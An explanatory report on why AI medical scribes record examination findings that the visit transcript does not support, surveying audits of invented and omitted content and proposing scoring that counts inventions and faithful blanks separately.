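# Why document-writing AI models record examinations that never took place, and how to train them to leave blanks

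## How an AI-written medical note is made, and what a blank in it means

An ambient scribe is software that listens to a medical visit and drafts the clinician's note. Health systems buy them mainly to cut the time doctors spend typing. Medical Economics (2026) reported a survey of 598 British general practitioners in which 40% were using one, and those users ran it in an average of 60% of consultations. Kevin Johnson, who runs applied informatics at the University of Pennsylvania Health System, said in KFF Health News' *Doctors Increasingly See AI Scribes in a Positive Light. But Hiccups Persist* that studies generally find the drafts at least as good as notes written the older way.

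Some drafts, however, contain findings from examinations that never took place. For *One note in three*, Fox, Markham and colleagues (2026) ran recorded and scripted consultations through three commercial scribes. In one telephone consultation, the clinician said they would normally examine the patient at this point but could not. The scribe's note included a physical-examination section describing the patient's rash.

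A language model can make the same error in any document it writes from a source. The source is everything the model received about the event it is documenting, which in medicine is usually the transcript of the visit.

### From the visit to the signed note

*Clinician Experiences With Ambient Scribe Technology to Assist With Documentation Burden* (Duggan, Gervase and colleagues, 2025) describes a typical routine. The clinician asks the patient and anyone else in the room for consent, starts recording in a phone app, and stops when the visit ends. In the study's pilot, Nuance's DAX Copilot then produced a full note or selected sections, usually in less than a minute.

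In that minute, a speech recogniser turns the recording into a transcript, and a language model turns the transcript into a note. Singapore General Hospital built its own scribe and has disclosed its components. According to *Impact of an Ambient AI Scribe Among Clinicians and Patients*, the tool identifies the speaker and the language of each word, and uses OpenAI's GPT-4o model to handle transcripts that mix languages before it condenses them into consultation notes. Commercial vendors tend to reveal less. Fox and colleagues could not find even a version number for any of the three products they studied.

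NHS England's *Guidance on the use of AI-enabled ambient scribing products* lists the same steps and adds that a template often fixes the note's structure, so the headings exist before the model writes anything. It also advises buyers to ask whether the audio processing removes long silences. There is usually such a silence while a doctor listens to a patient's chest, so the transcript may not show even the pause.

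Errors can enter at every step. *From Clinical Encounter to Draft Documentation*, a review of how these systems work, lists uncertain transcription, words attributed to the wrong speaker, content that nothing in the visit supports, and statements that stay in the note even though the speaker later corrected them.

The usual headings are history, examination, assessment and plan. The history is what the patient tells the clinician. The assessment (what the clinician thinks is wrong) and the plan (what happens next) also tend to come up in conversation, because the patient needs to know them. Doctors do the examination with their hands, eyes and ears, so less of it is spoken. In *Impact of Ambient Scribes on Primary Care Communication Pathways*, an interview and observation study, clinicians complained that a recording doesn't capture where a patient is pointing when they say "over here". They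 also complained that it misses pertinent negatives, the signs whose absence helps to rule out a disease, because doctors often note these without saying so aloud. The template includes an examination section just like the others, but the transcript contains the least information for it.

The clinician then reads the draft, corrects it and signs it. NHS England tells organisations to make sure users review and approve every output before anyone acts on it, and Leung, Coristine and Benis (2025), in *AI Scribes in Health Care*, treat review, revision and approval as part of an ambient scribe's purpose. A surgeon explaining the process to colleagues for AAOS, the American orthopaedic surgeons' society, advised reviewing the draft while memory of the visit is fresh. This is especially important for the examination section, because if the doctor examined something without speaking, the result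 is missing from the transcript and exists only in the doctor's memory.

### How a language model arrives at "clear"

A language model is a program that takes a stretch of text and assigns a probability to every possible next token, a token being a word or a piece of one. The software picks a token, adds it to the text, and runs the model again. A whole note comes out this way, and its probability is a product:

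P(note | transcript) = P(token 1 | transcript) × P(token 2 | transcript, token 1) × …

Developers first train such a model on a very large body of text, adjusting it to assign high probability to the token that actually came next. The model learns to write fluently, but what it writes may be false. *Why we need to be careful with LLMs in medicine* (2024) attributes plausible but inaccurate medical text to this narrow focus on producing text.

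Suppose the model has written a note as far as "Lungs:". The next token depends on the transcript, where the doctor may have said that the chest sounds fine, and on the patterns the model has learned from medical notes, in which "Lungs:" is very often followed by "clear". When the transcript has nothing about the lungs, the model has only those patterns to go on. It can still write "not documented", but those words have to be more probable than "clear" at that point in the note, which depends on training and instructions.

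Two kinds of further training can change those probabilities. In fine-tuning, a developer pairs each transcript with a reference note, which a human wrote and which serves as the target. The developer then adjusts the model to make each token of the reference note more probable given the transcript and the tokens before it. The adjustment has no separate term for whether the transcript supports the token. If the human wrote "lungs clear" from memory, the model learns to write it even when nothing in the transcript supports it.

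Reinforcement learning needs no target text. The model writes a note, a person or a program gives it a score (the reward), and training makes high-scoring outputs more likely. Whether the model learns to leave blanks therefore depends on how the score treats a blank compared with a guess. A hospital or vendor can also skip both kinds of training and instruct a general-purpose model, as the Singapore hospital did. The resulting scribe keeps whatever habits the model already had.

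### Four states of an examination item

A patient comes in with a sore throat. The doctor looks into the throat and says, "Your tonsils are swollen and red, but I can't see any pus." The doctor then puts a stethoscope to the patient's back, hears nothing wrong in the lungs, and says nothing. The doctor never touches the abdomen.

| State of the item | In this visit | Trace in the recording |
|---|---|---|
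| Examined and abnormal | Tonsils: swollen and red | The doctor's words |
| Examined and normal | Tonsils: no pus | The doctor's words |
| Not examined | Abdomen | None |
| Examined in silence | Lungs | None |

In the exam room there are only three possibilities, one of which is that the lungs were examined and normal. "Examined in silence" becomes a separate state because the scribe works from sound and can't detect an exam that nobody describes aloud.

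A scribe that receives only audio cannot tell the lungs from the abdomen. Imagine a second visit with exactly the same conversation, in which the doctor skipped the lungs as well. The two transcripts would be identical, so the model would face identical probabilities in both. A more capable model does not escape this, because the missing fact is not in its input. (Occasionally the conversation does settle the matter, as when the doctor says "I won't examine your tummy today" or the visit is a telephone call.)

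Physicians probably often examine patients without describing the examination aloud. One physician in *Physician Perspectives on Ambient AI Scribes* (Shah, Crowell and colleagues, 2025) found speaking the examination aloud "a little bit awkward", and a surgeon told KFF Health News that doing so during a sensitive examination can be insensitive to the patient.

Video can help an AI scribe omit less. *Vision-Enabled AI scribes reduce omissions in clinical conversations* tested one scribe on 100 simulated medication histories, with and without video. Overall accuracy was 98% with video and 81% with sound alone. For the strength and form of each medicine, accuracy was 97% with video and 28% without. With sound alone, the scribe marked 358 items as missing that were visible in the video, compared with 10 when it had the video. The test covered medicines, not examinations, but in both cases a scribe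 that has only sound can miss facts that are visible but not spoken. A human scribe in the room can also ask. Jennifer Geetter, a lawyer at McDermott, Will & Schulte, told Healthcare Dive that when a patient says something unclear, an AI scribe resolves the ambiguity silently, whereas a person would be more comfortable raising a question.

### What a reader learns from "normal", from "not examined" and from a gap

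Designers of electronic records have long distinguished a normal finding from an examination that was not done. openEHR, an open standard for structuring health records, has a data element called "No abnormality detected". openEHR's *Examination findings* defines it as a statement that no abnormality was detected "on physical examination", so the entry applies only if an examination took place. A skipped examination is recorded separately. Leslie's *Exclusion of examination* describes that record as a "positive statement" that nobody performed the examination, with room for a reason such as lack of time or equipment.

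*Valueset data absent reason*, from HL7, which publishes a widely used standard for exchanging health data, gives 15 codes for why a value is missing. "Not performed" means that nobody carried out the test or observation. "Unknown" means that a value is expected to exist but nobody knows it. "Not asked" means that the workflow never led to anyone learning the value.

For the sore-throat visit, the doctor could truthfully enter "not performed" for the abdomen. The software has only the transcript, which doesn't show whether the doctor examined the abdomen or the lungs, so it has grounds only for something like "unknown" for both. If it wrote "Lungs: not examined", the entry would be false, because the doctor did listen to them. "Not examined" is a factual claim about the visit, so it needs support from the transcript just as "clear" does, even though it sounds more cautious. "Not documented"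 means only that the transcript has no information.

Leaving the line out avoids a false statement, but readers must guess what the omission means. Leslie thinks it reasonable to assume that the record of a partial examination will contain only the completed parts, so a gap would mean "not done". A design discussion in openEHR's *normal statements* suggests that readers could also reasonably take the findings as normal if an examination record contains only normal statements. A clinician who reads the record that way may assume that the missing part was normal too.

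### Two drafts of the same visit

| Item | What happened | Faithful draft | Draft with invented findings |
|---|---|---|---|
| Throat | The doctor looked and described it aloud | Tonsils enlarged and red, no pus | Tonsils enlarged and red, no pus |
| Lungs | The doctor listened and said nothing | Not documented | Clear |
| Abdomen | The doctor did not touch it | Not documented | Soft |

To finish the faithful draft at review, the doctor only has to replace the entry for the lungs with "clear" and the entry for the abdomen with "not examined". The signed note is then complete and true. The other draft already looks finished, and to correct it the doctor has to notice that "soft", an ordinary word to find in the abdomen entry, is a finding from an examination that did not happen.

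An invented finding is a statement in the document that the source does not support, even if it happens to be true. "Abdomen soft" and "lungs clear" are both invented findings, although the lungs were clear. UTHealth Houston's compliance page *Introducing – The AI Scribe* uses a narrower definition, reserving "hallucination" for details that are plausible but incorrect. Someone who was in the room can apply that definition, but a reader who has only the transcript and the note can't tell whether the lungs were clear. That reader can still check whether the transcript supports the words. Bahamonde (2026), in *AI hallucinations in medicine are more than made-up facts*, makes a related distinction between what a clinician observed, inferred and verified, and warns that unverified does not mean false.

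An omitted finding is something the source establishes and the document should record but does not. A draft that left out the red tonsils would have an omitted finding. The missing lung result in the faithful draft does not count as one, because the transcript never established it.

A marked blank is an explicit entry such as "not examined" or "not documented", not a line left out without comment. A draft that dropped the abdomen line would contain no invention, no omission and no marked blank.

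A transcript can support a statement in the note without containing the same words. A good note turns everyday speech into clinical language, so "big and red" can properly become "enlarged and erythematous". Chiranthan (2026), in *Beyond Literal Summarization*, scored AI-written notes twice. The average hallucination rate was 35% when anything not explicitly in the transcript was flagged, and 9% when legitimate clinical translation and inference were accepted. Much of the difficulty is in the assessment and plan, which require reasoning beyond what was said. Examination findings leave less room for inference, because reasoning about a sore throat can't establish what the doctor heard through a stethoscope. Some findings are still hard to judge. If the doctor says "chest sounds fine" and the draft has "clear on both sides", the words "on both sides" go slightly beyond the source.

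### Why an invented normal can do harm even when it is true

In the sore-throat visit, "lungs clear" is correct. But the model would have been just as likely to write it if the doctor had heard crackles and not mentioned them, or had not listened at all, because all three visits leave the same transcript. The phrase therefore gives no information about this patient's lungs, though the next clinician will read it as an examination finding.

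Suppose, for illustration, that 5 of every 100 such patients have a chest infection, and a doctor who listens catches 3 of the 5 and raises no false alarms. Of the 97 patients for whom the doctor records "lungs clear", 2 are infected, or about 2%. Now suppose nobody listens and the software writes "lungs clear" for all 100. Each patient's risk of infection is still 5%, but a reader who takes the entry for an examination result will assume it is about 2%. The entry is true for 95 of the 100 patients, but it doesn't help the reader identify the other five.

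An invented normal finding also discourages the next clinician from looking. Glandular fever is one cause of a sore throat, and it can enlarge the spleen, which doctors check for by pressing on the abdomen. A colleague who sees the patient a week later and reads "abdomen soft" has reason to think somebody has done this check, whereas "not examined" would make clear that it still needs doing. If the colleague does examine the patient and feels a large spleen, the invented entry makes the enlargement look new, even though nobody checked for it at the first visit.

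Skipped examinations harm patients, although how often is unclear. *Inadequacies of Physical Examination as a Cause of Medical Errors* (Verghese, Charlton and colleagues, 2015) gathered 208 accounts from physicians of examinations that were missed or went wrong. According to Stanford Medicine 25's *Medical Errors and Adverse Events from a Missed or Inadequate Physical Exam*, nobody did the examination in 63% of the cases, and 76% involved a missed or delayed diagnosis. These figures describe failures that physicians remembered, so they don't show how often such failures occur in ordinary practice. None of the cases involved an AI scribe. The paper also notes that such oversights are hard to study by reviewing charts. Invented findings would make this harder, since a reviewer who reads "abdomen soft" has no reason to suspect that nobody examined the abdomen.

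## How often AI scribes record examinations that did not happen

The most detailed count of invented examinations is from Fox and colleagues, who found about 13 in AI-written notes of 10 telephone consultations. They could not calculate a rate from this count because they did not know how many of their other consultations were also remote. Most other audits report broader measures, such as the share of notes with any invented content or any error. Their results range from about 1% to 70%, and much of that variation comes from differences in how the auditors counted.

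### A census of three commercial scribes

Fox and colleagues tested three commercial products, which they call Scribes A, B and C, on 142 consultations. Fifty-seven came from PriMock57, a public collection of recorded British primary-care consultations between real clinicians and actors. Another 45 were simulated visits to American clinics. The researchers wrote the other 40 themselves, and in 30 of those they planted details that scribes tend to mishandle. None of the consultations involved real patients. Scribes B and C listened to the audio, while Scribe A received the transcript and wrote two notes per consultation, using two templates. The products wrote 565 notes in total, most of them in August 2026.

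The researchers used language models in two stages to check the notes against the transcripts. In the first, Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 went through every note 12 times. Eleven passes were each for one known type of error, such as a wrong dose or a patient's history written up as an examination, and the twelfth was for anything else. The model found 13,678 candidate errors and rated 5,898 of them important enough to pursue. Nobody audited the rest.

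In the second stage, two models from different companies, Claude Opus 5 again and OpenAI's GPT-5.5, tried to refute each candidate. Both saw the full note and transcript and were told to reject the candidate if rejecting it was at all defensible. A candidate survived if both models kept it, or if they disagreed and a third model voted to keep it. About one in ten candidates survived, 618 in total.

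Those 618 findings came from 177 notes, or 31.3% of the total (95% confidence interval 27.0% to 35.6%). The figure depends on the mix of consultations. At least one finding appeared in 43.4% of the notes from PriMock57, compared with 13.5% of the notes from the ten scripts written without planted details. The figure also reflects the products' lack of access to patient records, which could have prevented many of the errors. In one recording the patient's name was inaudible, and the note called the patient "Gemzar", a brand of chemotherapy. Excluding invented names, sexes and calendar dates, the share of notes with an error falls to 24.8%.

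Two clinicians checked samples of candidate errors without knowing which ones the panel had kept. Of those it had kept, a physician who co-wrote the paper upheld 20 of 21, and a clinician with no part in the study upheld 12 of 12. The clinicians also judged as genuine all 13 candidates in the samples that the panel had rated important and then rejected. The panel's list therefore seems to contain few false alarms but to miss real errors. The check is weak, since the clinicians accepted 45 of the 46 candidates and may have been inclined to agree. The authors also sell tools for evaluating AI, although they used none of them in the study.

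### Examinations in the notes of telephone calls

The panel upheld 42 findings in which the note of a telephone consultation described a physical examination. Of these, 31 were in Scribe C's notes, 11 were in Scribe B's, and none were in Scribe A's. The model that graded severity rated all 42 as critical, the grade for errors that could plausibly change a patient's care or safety.

The 42 findings represent about 13 distinct errors, because several of the 12 passes could report the same mistake and the researchers counted every report that survived. For example, one invented description of a rash might be counted once as a false examination and again as fabricated content. Across the census, the 618 findings represent about 265 distinct errors.

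All 42 came from 10 consultations whose transcripts show that no examination took place. Fox and colleagues had no reliable label for which of the other 132 consultations were remote. The 10 could be nearly all the remote consultations in the collection or a small part of them, so the researchers report a count rather than a rate.

Another 13 findings, from four consultations, concern vital signs such as temperature and blood pressure. The notes listed values that nobody had measured at the visit or that differed from what the speaker said. One patient reported a temperature of 37°C taken at home, and Scribe C's note listed it among the vital signs as 13.7°C.

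Another 20 findings, from eight consultations, involve counselling that the clinician never gave, or symptoms that the note recorded as absent although nobody had asked about them. In one case, the clinician asked whether a previous doctor had discussed the risks of aspirin, and the note recorded that the clinician had given this advice during the visit. These errors concern the conversation rather than the examination, but recording a symptom as absent when nobody asked about it is much like writing "lungs clear" when nobody listened to the lungs, because the note gives the expected answer without any information from the source.

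For another 16 findings, from four consultations, the notes recorded swelling or redness as absent when the transcript showed it was present. One patient described inflamed knees and the examination found them swollen and red, but the note recorded both signs as absent. Leaving these findings blank would also have been wrong, because the transcript contained them.

These errors were all in drafts that no clinician reviewed or signed, so the census doesn't show how many of them would have reached a patient's record.

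### Three kinds of examination error

An entry in the examination section can be false in different ways, and the remedy depends on which one it is.

| Kind of error | Example | What the source contains | Faithful entry |
|---|---|---|---|
| Default normal | "Abdomen soft", after a visit in which nobody mentioned the abdomen | Nothing | "Not documented" |
| Patient's account rewritten as an examination | A patient describes a rash by telephone, and the note describes it as if the clinician had seen it | The patient's description | The description, under history, and "not examined" under examination |
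| Home measurement entered as the clinic's | A temperature taken at home appears among the vital signs | A number, and the fact that the patient measured it | "37°C at home, reported by patient" |

In the second and third kinds, the information came from the visit, but the note misstates who observed it. Moving the information to the history and attributing it to the patient corrects the error. A default normal has no basis in the visit, so only a blank is faithful to the source. The harm also differs, because a patient's description of a rash is still informative under the wrong heading, while a default "abdomen soft" gives no information about the patient.

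The 42 telephone findings belong mainly to the second kind, since the researchers labeled the group as history written as an objective examination. A few may be default normals, which have no group of their own in the census. The home temperature is an example of the third kind, although its group of 13 also includes numbers that the software got wrong.

The census could have missed fabricated examinations partly because the software that sorted the findings formed a group only when it had at least ten similar ones. More importantly, the models on the panel had instructions to reject any candidate that was "a normal documentation convention" or clinically immaterial, and a reviewer could easily put "abdomen soft" under either heading. The panel kept 18 of the 225 candidates (8.0%) from the pass that looked for examination findings with no examination behind them, compared with 24.6% of candidates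 for fabricated content in general. It rejected one candidate, which concerned skin findings recorded as an examination, on the grounds that the consultation was not purely history-taking, but the independent clinician judged the entry a genuine and critical error.

Telephone calls also make this kind of error easier to prove. When the patient is in the room, the clinician could always have examined them without speaking, so the transcript can't prove that no examination took place. Reported cases may therefore be concentrated in telephone calls more because reviewers can be sure of the error there than because scribes make it most often there.

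The clearest published example of a scribe recording a normal finding by default comes from a purchasing exercise in Canada. Supply Ontario, the province's procurement agency, gave every bidding vendor the same two simulated recordings, and medical professionals compared the resulting notes with what was said. The Auditor General of Ontario reviewed the exercise in *Use of Artificial Intelligence in the Ontario Government* (2026) and reported that scribes from 9 of the 20 approved vendors invented information. One of the evaluators' examples was "no masses found", although nobody in the recordings had discussed masses. The auditor doesn't report how many notes contained the phrase, or whether it referred to an examination by hand or to a scan.

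Other errors were more common in that test. Twelve of the 20 scribes recorded a different drug from the one the doctor prescribed, and 17 missed key details about the patient's mental health in at least one of the two notes. The real performance may have been worse, because vendors generated the notes out of the evaluators' sight. Vendors had to attest that they had not edited the notes, but the Auditor General of Ontario warned that a vendor could have processed a recording several times before submitting a note. Accuracy counted for only 4% of the total score, with no minimum mark for passing.

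Clinicians have also reported measurements that nobody mentioned. Memon, Brand and colleagues (2026), in *Performance, acceptability, and impact of ambient listening scribe technology*, evaluated a 16-week trial at the Gold Coast hospital service in Australia. Of the 43 clinicians who answered the survey, 47% had seen hallucinations in the scribe's output, and a fifth of those said they occurred frequently. The invented content included weights, blood pressures, drug allergies, smoking status and living arrangements. When a note contains a blood pressure that nobody discussed, there may have been no measurement, or a nurse may have taken one without reading it aloud. The survey can't distinguish these cases, and it doesn't report how many notes were affected.

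There is a small, careful count of the second kind of error and a few clear cases of the third. These studies give examples of default normals but don't count them separately from other inventions.

### Audits that counted all invented content

The clinician who saw the patient is best placed to recognise a normal finding that the scribe filled in by default. In *Quality of Clinical Notes Created by Ambient Listening Generative AI* (Taylor, Jost and colleagues, 2026), 31 physicians at the University of California, Davis, tried an ambient scribe in July and August 2024 and assessed 356 of their own drafts, usually on the day of the visit. They found hallucinations in 41 drafts (11.5%) and omissions in 64 (18%). Another 33 (9.3%) contained something from the visit that the scribe had included by mistake or attributed to the wrong person. The physicians rated the potential harm of each error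 from 0 to 5 and gave nine of the hallucinations a 4 or 5.

These figures use different definitions from the ones in this report. The survey described a hallucination as inaccurate information that nobody had discussed. In the earlier sore-throat example, "lungs clear" would not have counted, because the guess happened to be true. The survey described an omission as anything the physician would have included when writing the note without AI, so faithfully leaving the lungs as "not documented" could have counted as one.

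Taylor and colleagues also relied on volunteers, most of whom assessed fewer than the 20 notes requested. Their published examples include advice on substance abuse that the clinician never gave, which resembles the invented counselling in the census. None of the published examples includes an invented examination finding.

Scripted visits avoid the problem of examinations that doctors perform without describing them aloud. *Accuracy and Safety of AI-Enabled Scribe Technology* (Biro, 2025) used scripts made from recordings of 11 real outpatient visits. Residents, who are doctors in specialist training, read the physician's part aloud while one of two commercial scribes listened, then checked the draft notes for errors. No examinations took place during the readings, so any examination finding that appeared in a draft but not in the script had to be invented.

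The residents found 127 errors across 31 of the 44 drafts (70%). Omissions made up 83% of one product's errors and 54% of the other's. Additions, which would include a normal finding filled in by default, made up 4% and 11%, or ten errors in all. Biro does not break down the additions by section of the note, so the ten may or may not include an examination finding. The one published example from an examination section is an omission, in which the draft didn't specify which ear a finding concerned.

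Comparing AI scribes with human writers is harder, because doctors who saw the patient know things that the scribe does not. In *Assessing the quality of AI-generated clinical notes*, Palm, Manikantan and colleagues (2025) gave both the same source: recordings of 97 real visits from the scribe company Suki, where several of the researchers worked. Physicians who had not attended the visits wrote notes from the recordings and transcripts. Clinicians then compared each physician's note with Suki's, without knowing which was which, and identified hallucinations in 31% of the AI notes and 20% of the physicians' notes.

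The 20% is for physicians working only from a recording, who also wrote things that colleagues regarded as made up. It is not an error rate for doctors documenting their own patients, whose notes can also describe examinations that nobody performed. The gap between 20% and 31% is less clear than it looks because only one physician per specialty wrote the comparison notes, and because reviewers answered a single yes-or-no question about hallucination, so a note with one invented phrase counted the same as a note with five. Reviewers also found the AI notes considerably less succinct, and wordier notes have more room for errors. Even so, they preferred the AI note more often than the physician's (47% to 39%).

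The lowest figure comes from the study with the most laborious method, *A framework to assess clinical safety and hallucination rates of LLMs* (Asgari, Montaña-Brown and colleagues, 2025). The team, affiliated with the scribe company Tortus, produced 450 AI-written notes by running 18 experiments with 25 PriMock57 transcripts each. Fifty doctors checked the notes sentence by sentence, with two doctors on each note and a senior clinician to settle disagreements. Of the 12,999 sentences in the notes, 191 (1.47%) had no support in the transcript. The doctors judged that 84 of the 191 could affect diagnosis or treatment if nobody corrected them. They also found that the notes left out 1,712 of the 49,590 transcript sentences (3.45%), 286 of them important.

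The 1.47% is an average over very different systems. One experiment with a structured prompt produced 9 hallucinations in 25 notes. Another, in which the model first broke the transcript into separate facts and then wrote the note from those, produced 54. Asgari and colleagues found hallucinations with major consequences in every section of the note, most often in the plan. They sorted hallucinations into fabrications, negations, errors of context and errors of causality, and a normal finding recorded by default could fall under more than one of these.

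### Why the rates disagree

*MEDAI-LLM-SUMM*, a checklist for reporting studies of AI-written medical summaries, gives a range of 1.47% to 61.6% for published hallucination rates. Part of such a range comes from studies using different denominators.

| Study | Who judged | What the figure counts | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Asgari and colleagues | Two doctors with the transcript | Sentences with invented content | 1.47% |
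| Taylor and colleagues | The physician who saw the patient | Notes with invented content | 11.5% |
| Palm and colleagues | Two clinicians with the recording | Notes with invented content | 31% |
| Fox and colleagues | AI models told to refute | Notes with any surviving error | 31.3% |
| Auditor General of Ontario | Medical professionals | Vendors with invented content in either of two notes | 45% |
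| Memon and colleagues | Clinicians answering a survey | Clinicians who had seen invented content | 47% |
| Biro | The resident who read the script | Notes with any error | 70% |

Some rough arithmetic puts the figures for invented content on the same footing. The notes that Asgari and colleagues studied averaged 29 sentences. If the unsupported sentences fell at random, the share of notes with at least one would be

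1 − (1 − 0.0147)²⁹ ≈ 35%.

If all 20 Ontario scribes were equally prone to invention and both recordings were equally difficult, about 26% of notes would have to contain an invention for 45% of scribes to fail at least once in two notes. When converted to rates per note, the 1.47% and 45% figures are both close to the 31% from Palm and colleagues.

The Australian survey points the other way. Clinicians in that trial used the scribe for an average of 75 consultations each. At that level of use, about half would encounter at least one hallucination even if only 1% of notes contained one. The survey could include only errors that busy clinicians noticed and remembered, so it is probably a better guide to which errors stand out than to how many there are. Before the trial, a senior clinician at the same hospital scored 18 of the scribe's notes, which averaged 4.83 out of 5 for freedom from hallucination.

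Even with the same denominator, the rates differ threefold, from 11.5% to 35%. Different products and patients must account for some of that gap, but Fox and colleagues showed that reviewers can produce a much larger one on identical notes when they follow different instructions about what counts as an error.

They drew 115 notes from their census, containing 1,295 of the candidate errors, and had Claude Opus 5 judge every candidate again, changing only the instruction. The original, strict instruction was to refute each candidate if possible, excuse justified inference and normal documentation conventions, and reject anything doubtful. The new, lenient instruction was to apply the standard of "an informal reviewer" about to sign the note, and to keep anything a reasonable reviewer would want corrected, however minor or arguable.

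| Reviewer and instruction | Candidates kept, of 1,295 | Notes with at least one error, of 115 |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5, strict | 121 (9.3%) | 27.8% |
| GPT-5.5, strict | 230 (17.8%) | 54.8% |
| Both models with a tie-break, strict | 134 (10.3%) | 27.8% |
| Claude Opus 5, lenient | 1,023 (79.0%) | 96.5% |

With the lenient instruction, the model changed its verdict from "reject" to "keep" on 902 candidates and never the reverse, so nearly every note was now counted as having an error. The choice of reviewer had a smaller effect. Under the same strict instruction, GPT-5.5 found errors in about twice as many notes as Claude Opus 5.

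Neither 27.8% nor 96.5% is the true error rate, because these notes have no independent answer key. The clinicians who accepted all 13 rejected candidates seem closer to the lenient standard. Two other teams have seen the same effect on a smaller scale. Vachhani and colleagues report in *Beyond Literal Summarization* that the hallucination rate fell by about three-quarters when the scoring accepted reasonable clinical inference. In a vendor's preprint that Fox and colleagues cite, unaided clinicians found errors in 6.2% of notes, while an automated reviewer found them in 24.4% of the same notes.

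Under the lenient instruction, the model kept at least 63% of the candidates in every category large enough to compare, including unsupported examination findings. If the sample is typical, the 225 examination candidates in the full census would have produced more than 140 findings under that instruction instead of 18. Many of the extra findings would be minor or debatable, and some might well be normal findings entered by default, which a strict reviewer can leave unflagged because doctors usually write that way.

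The standard also affects which errors seem most common. Omissions were a majority of the errors for both of Biro's products but only 23.1% of the findings in the census. A reviewer can call something an omission only after deciding that the note should have included it, and a reviewer told to refute findings can usually argue that it didn't need to. The panel kept 6.1% of the candidates from the pass that looked for omissions, a quarter of the proportion it kept for fabricated content. But 15.4% of the notes in the census had at least one omission, close to the 18% that Taylor and colleagues found.

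The choice of standard can even change how the products rank. Under the strict standard, the share of candidates the panel kept was 4.5 times as large for the worst-scoring scribe as for the best. Under the lenient standard, the ratio fell to 1.2, and Scribes B and C swapped places in the ranking. A hospital therefore can't use vendors' published rates to tell which of two scribes invents fewer findings. It would have to run both on the same consultations and give its reviewers one written instruction, and the result might hold only for that instruction.

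## Scoring what a document invented and what it omitted

A single error rate hides the trade-off between inventions and omissions. A scribe could avoid all omissions by filling in every line of the template, or all inventions by leaving every line blank. To distinguish a careful scribe from these two extremes, a scorer has to count inventions and omissions separately and compare each count with the number of chances the scribe had to make that error.

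### Scoring one field at a time

The simplest case is a form with a fixed list of fields, such as the examination section of a template. For each field, the scorer checks whether the source supports a value, then checks what the document contains.

| | Document gives a value | Document has a marked blank | Document has nothing |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Source supports a value** | Correct if the values match, otherwise a wrong value | Omitted finding | Omitted finding |
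| **Source supports no value** | Invented finding | Faithful blank | Silent gap |

Let S be the number of supported fields and U the number of unsupported ones. Among the supported fields, the document gets C right, gives a wrong value in W and leaves O empty. Among the unsupported fields, it fills I. Then:

invention rate = I / U

omission rate = O / S

precision = C / (C + W + I)

recall = C / S

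Precision is the share of the document's values that are right. Recall is the share of the supported values that the document records correctly, and it equals 1 minus the omission rate if there are no wrong values. A wrong value lowers precision and recall but appears in neither of the two rates, so wrong values need their own rate, W / S. Scribe C's 13.7°C for a home reading of 37°C is a wrong value, since the remedy is to write the right number rather than leave a blank.

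The formulas treat a marked blank and a silent gap alike because neither is an invention. But readers have to guess what a silent gap means, so reporting how many unsupported fields have a marked blank is also useful. A scorer should accept "not examined" as a faithful blank only if the source shows that nobody did the examination.

### Ten examination fields, two models

Suppose a template has ten examination fields. The doctor describes normal findings aloud for four of them, and the transcript contains nothing about the other six. Model A enters a normal finding in all ten. Model B enters three of the four spoken findings and writes "not documented" in the other seven fields.

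| Score | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Supported fields filled correctly | 4 of 4 | 3 of 4 |
| Unsupported fields filled | 6 of 6 | 0 of 6 |
| Recall | 1.0 | 0.75 |
| Precision | 0.4 | 1.0 |
| Omission rate | 0 | 0.25 |
| Invention rate | 1.0 | 0 |
| Matches with a reference note that lists all ten as normal | 10 of 10 | 3 of 10 |

Model B made one error and Model A made six. A third model that left all ten fields blank would also have an invention rate of 0, so that rate means little without the omission rate.

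In the last row, the scorer uses the doctor's own note as the answer key. Model A now has a perfect score and Model B appears to have missed seven findings, although neither document has changed. Six of those seven are blanks that Model B was right to leave. The doctor's note may be entirely true, because the doctor may have examined all ten items and described only four aloud, but the source contains findings for only those four. To measure invention, the answer key has to come from the source, because a key taken from the note rewards Model A for guessing.

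*Knowledge Graph-Augmented Ambient AI for Clinical Note Generation* (Hossain, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) describes two ways a clinician's note can mislead when used to score a model's note. If the clinician wrote something without saying it aloud, the model appears to have omitted it. If the clinician heard something and chose not to write it down, a model that includes it appears to have made it up. The second problem can be large, since therapists' notes from the study's 45 rehabilitation sessions contained about one word for every thirteen spoken. Hossain and colleagues therefore had five independent judges decide whether the transcript supported each claim in the clinician's note. This separates what the model omitted from information that no audio-based system could have captured.

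Evaluators can also build the key without a clinician's note. Fox, Markham and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence*, did so after finding errors in every public reference note they checked. One model extracted a list of facts from the transcript alone, and three other models audited the list. The team tested the method on consultations they had written themselves from known lists of facts, and it recovered 646 of 650 (99.4%). Real conversations are messier, so that figure is probably optimistic. A template field is supported if the list has an entry for it and unsupported otherwise.

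### Null and missing values in other forms

Researchers who test models on business documents face the same scoring problem. In *ExtractBench*, Ferguson, Pennington and colleagues (2026) gave models 35 PDFs, including credit agreements, company filings and résumés, and asked them to fill in a form for each in JSON, a text format that pairs each field's name with a value. Human annotators built the answer key from the PDFs, which took about eight hours for each company filing.

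Ferguson and colleagues call a field present if it has a value, null if the output includes it but marks it as empty, and missing if the output doesn't include it at all. In a medical note, null corresponds to a marked blank and missing to an unmarked gap. The researchers classify an error as an omission when the answer key has a value but the field is missing from the output, and as a hallucination when the answer key has null but the model supplies a value.

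They tested six models, including GPT-5.2, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.5, all of which newer models have since replaced. Only 107 of the 210 outputs (51%) were valid JSON that fitted the form. Every field of an invalid output counted as a failure, and no model produced a valid output for the largest form, which had 369 fields and accounted for 84% of all fields scored. As a result, only 4.6% of fields passed overall, compared with 72.9% within valid outputs.

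Many outputs failed for reasons unrelated to the content, such as an empty response or a stray comma. Ferguson and colleagues then tried constrained decoding, which blocks any token that would break the format. The share of valid outputs fell to 37%, partly because all three providers' systems rejected the résumé form outright. The benchmark usefully defines the two errors, but the team published no separate rate for either, so the results don't show how often the models invented a value for an empty field.

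A later benchmark with the same name, *ExtractBench* (2026), gives credit for a correct blank. Each single-value field counts in the denominators of both precision and recall, whether or not the source has a value for it. Under that rule, Model A would score 0.4 on both measures and Model B would score 0.9, for three correct values and six correct blanks. The ranking is right, but the score has two weaknesses:

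- An invented value costs exactly as much as an omitted one, so the score doesn't reveal which error a model tends to make.
- A document with every field blank would score 0.6, and on a form where the source supports only 5 fields in 100 it would score 0.95.

This benchmark also scores a missing field the same as an explicit null, so a silent gap earns as much as a marked blank.

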